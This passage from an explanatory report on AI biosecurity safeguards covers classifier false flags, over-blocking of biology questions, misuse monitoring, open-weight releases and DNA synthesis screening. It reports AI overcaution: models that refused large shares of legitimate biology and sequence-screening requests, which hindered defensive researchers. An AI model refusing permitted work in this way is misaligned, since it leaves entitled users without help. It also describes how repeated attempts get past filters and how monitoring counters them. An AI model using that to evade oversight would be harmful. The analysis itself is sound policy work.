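The company can also bring in new information. Suppose it checks the identity and earlier conversations of everyone the classifier flags, and this second check also catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. About 100 honest requests would remain alongside 9.8 malicious ones, or roughly ten to one. This works only if the second check uses information the first didn't. An employee who rereads the same request will probably make the same mistake as the classifier, because a man who wants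 a weapon and a microbiology student can ask for help in identical words. But the student can show that she is enrolled in a course, and the man may have revealed his purpose in an earlier conversation.

### What over-blocking does to defenders

The 10,000 false flags would fall unevenly on honest users. A classifier flags requests that resemble weapons work, and the honest users whose requests most resemble it are those who study dangerous pathogens, develop vaccines or design ways to detect an attack. If half the false flags fell on 500 such specialists, each would get ten on average, while most other users would never get one.

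Something like this happened with Fable 5. Anthropic reported at its release that the model's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company initially blocked almost all questions about biology. Blocked questions went to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. This arrangement, called a fallback, is gentler than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, but biologists were paying for a model they mostly couldn't use for their work.

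In August, the company announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The change mainly helps people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Constantin notes that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained off limits, so the specialists closest to the problem gained least. A company can always reduce false flags by flagging less, so it should also report the share of dangerous requests caught before and after the change.

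Refusals can directly hinder defensive work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well language models screen genetic sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. Someone using either model to check designs for safety would therefore get no answer for nearly half of them, and most of the missing answers would be for the dangerous designs, where they matter most. A refusal wasn't a reliable warning either, since Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences. The smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, so the better-protected models were less dependable for this defensive job.

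Strict blocking can also drive people away. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said in Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If honest researchers move to models with weaker safeguards, the original developer's figures will look safer, but the public will benefit much less than those figures suggest.

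### Watching for misuse

Classifiers act during a conversation, whereas monitoring can connect conversations over weeks. Anthropic said in 2025 that it monitored all its models in this way but used its real-time biology classifiers only on those it thought might be dangerous. A developer looks for suspicious patterns, investigates the accounts involved, and can then restrict or ban them. Restricting an account does less damage than banning it if the suspicion is wrong. In its September 2026 cases, Anthropic moved some suspicious accounts to older, weaker models (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

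Monitoring is most useful against repeated attempts. In an earlier example, someone who made 300 attempts against a filter with a 1% failure rate had about a 95% chance of getting through. If the company closed his account after 20 attempts, his chance would fall to about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). He could open another account, so the benefit depends on how hard that is. The company also has to be careful about what it counts as an attempt, because an honest virologist may be flagged more quickly than he is.

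Reviewing past conversations requires storing them, and a drug company may not want its unpublished research on another firm's computers. Anthropic's solution is to keep the records in cloud storage that the customer controls, which it planned to phase in from late 2026. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no records kept, which presumably leaves investigators with less to examine.

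Monitoring is probably the hardest of these controls to verify, because a company can't count the cases it missed. It could have testers imitate misuse from ordinary-looking accounts, and measure how many of these cases its investigators find and how quickly. It should also confirm that each control is switched on. The 133 million contractor exchanges went ahead without Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which could have happened however well the classifiers performed in tests.

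### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run and modify the models on their own computers. This removes most of the controls described so far.

| Control | Developer runs the model | Developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Lasts while the weights are secure | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
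| Vetted access | Developer can grant or withdraw it | None |
| Trained refusal | Works, with some failures | Further training can remove it cheaply |
| Classifiers | Can check every request | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring and bans | Possible | Impossible |
| Recall after a mistake | Possible | Impossible |

There are still good reasons to publish models. O'Brien and colleagues say the benefits include transparency, open research and less concentration of power, and they published their own models so that others could study how filtering works. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to anyone. A vaccine researcher whose questions keep triggering a company's classifier can use a downloaded model without asking permission.

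The main argument against publishing a model is that it can't be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs can tighten the safeguards immediately, but it can do nothing about copies that other people already have. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to lag only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If the same gap held in biology, open models would have matched that model by about May 2026, and the restrictions on closed models would have delayed access to its abilities by a year at most.

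Supporters of openness can reply that one more open model adds little risk when similar ones are already available. This is often true of a single release, but five companies that each reason this way could together double the risk. The argument also doesn't apply to the first open model with a new ability. The disagreement depends largely on whether defenders can make good use of the delay and on how much the model adds to what people can already do. Neither question has a general answer, so it makes sense to decide model by model.

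A developer that intends to publish a model should test it without refusals or classifiers and after determined retraining, because an attacker could remove those safeguards and retrain it. This is especially important for specialised biological models, which developers usually publish and which Maiwald and colleagues note are smaller and easier to modify than the leading language models. Filtering has been the usual safeguard for these models. The $80 result suggests that it can prevent casual misuse, but not misuse by someone with the right data and some expertise.

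### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can explain biology to a novice but can't supply biological material. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, so those companies have a chance to stop a dangerous project by screening orders. Screening means comparing each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer is legitimate. It works whichever AI model the customer used, including one with published weights, but it doesn't address chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

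On 3 June 2026, a broad group of scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asking US legislators to make screening mandatory. The signatories want the rule to cover machines that make DNA as well as orders for it, and they want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed. They say that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, and they call the evidence on how AI affects present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They are concerned that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode as models improve.

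The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the letter, as did the Nobel laureate David Baker, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The AI executives were asking for rules on another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), one of the letter's two organisers. These manufacturers would benefit from a uniform rule because it would stop competitors from saving money by not screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself, among the main policy risks.

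The White House issued a national DNA screening policy on 5 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who violates it can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against her whole institution.

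Verification is the policy's most useful feature. Suppliers previously vouched for their own screening, but NIST will now set standards, check the screening software and test suppliers with simulated attacks. AI developers have no equivalent and mostly still choose and grade their own tests. However, NIST's work depends on funding, and a later administration could revise the policy.

The policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals that use only private money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market by combining a House bill with a Senate bill. The Senate bill, introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. Complete coverage matters here, as it does with AI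 models, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

Screening appears cheap relative to its benefits. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and notes that free screening software has reduced the cost. But the paper argues for a mandate, and any such ratio depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. For honest researchers, the main burdens are delay and paperwork. Like false flags, these fall most heavily on people who work with dangerous pathogens.

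Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. Targets for both security and access are sensible, because a supplier could meet the security targets by rejecting every order that looked unusual.

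They also want enough secrecy that an attacker can't work out which suppliers might let an order through. That secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to check, as it does with tests of AI models. An official tester such as NIST can ease the problem by examining suppliers privately and publishing only overall figures.

Monrad and colleagues no longer think that the usual form of screening is enough by itself. They say it needs to change because of technical advances in the previous six months, including more capable AI agents, and that they would give it lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio is now also looking at other points in the supply chain, such as contract laboratories, and at ways to report signs of misuse to the police. If a supplier refuses a suspicious order without telling anyone, the buyer can try another supplier that doesn't know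 about the first attempt.
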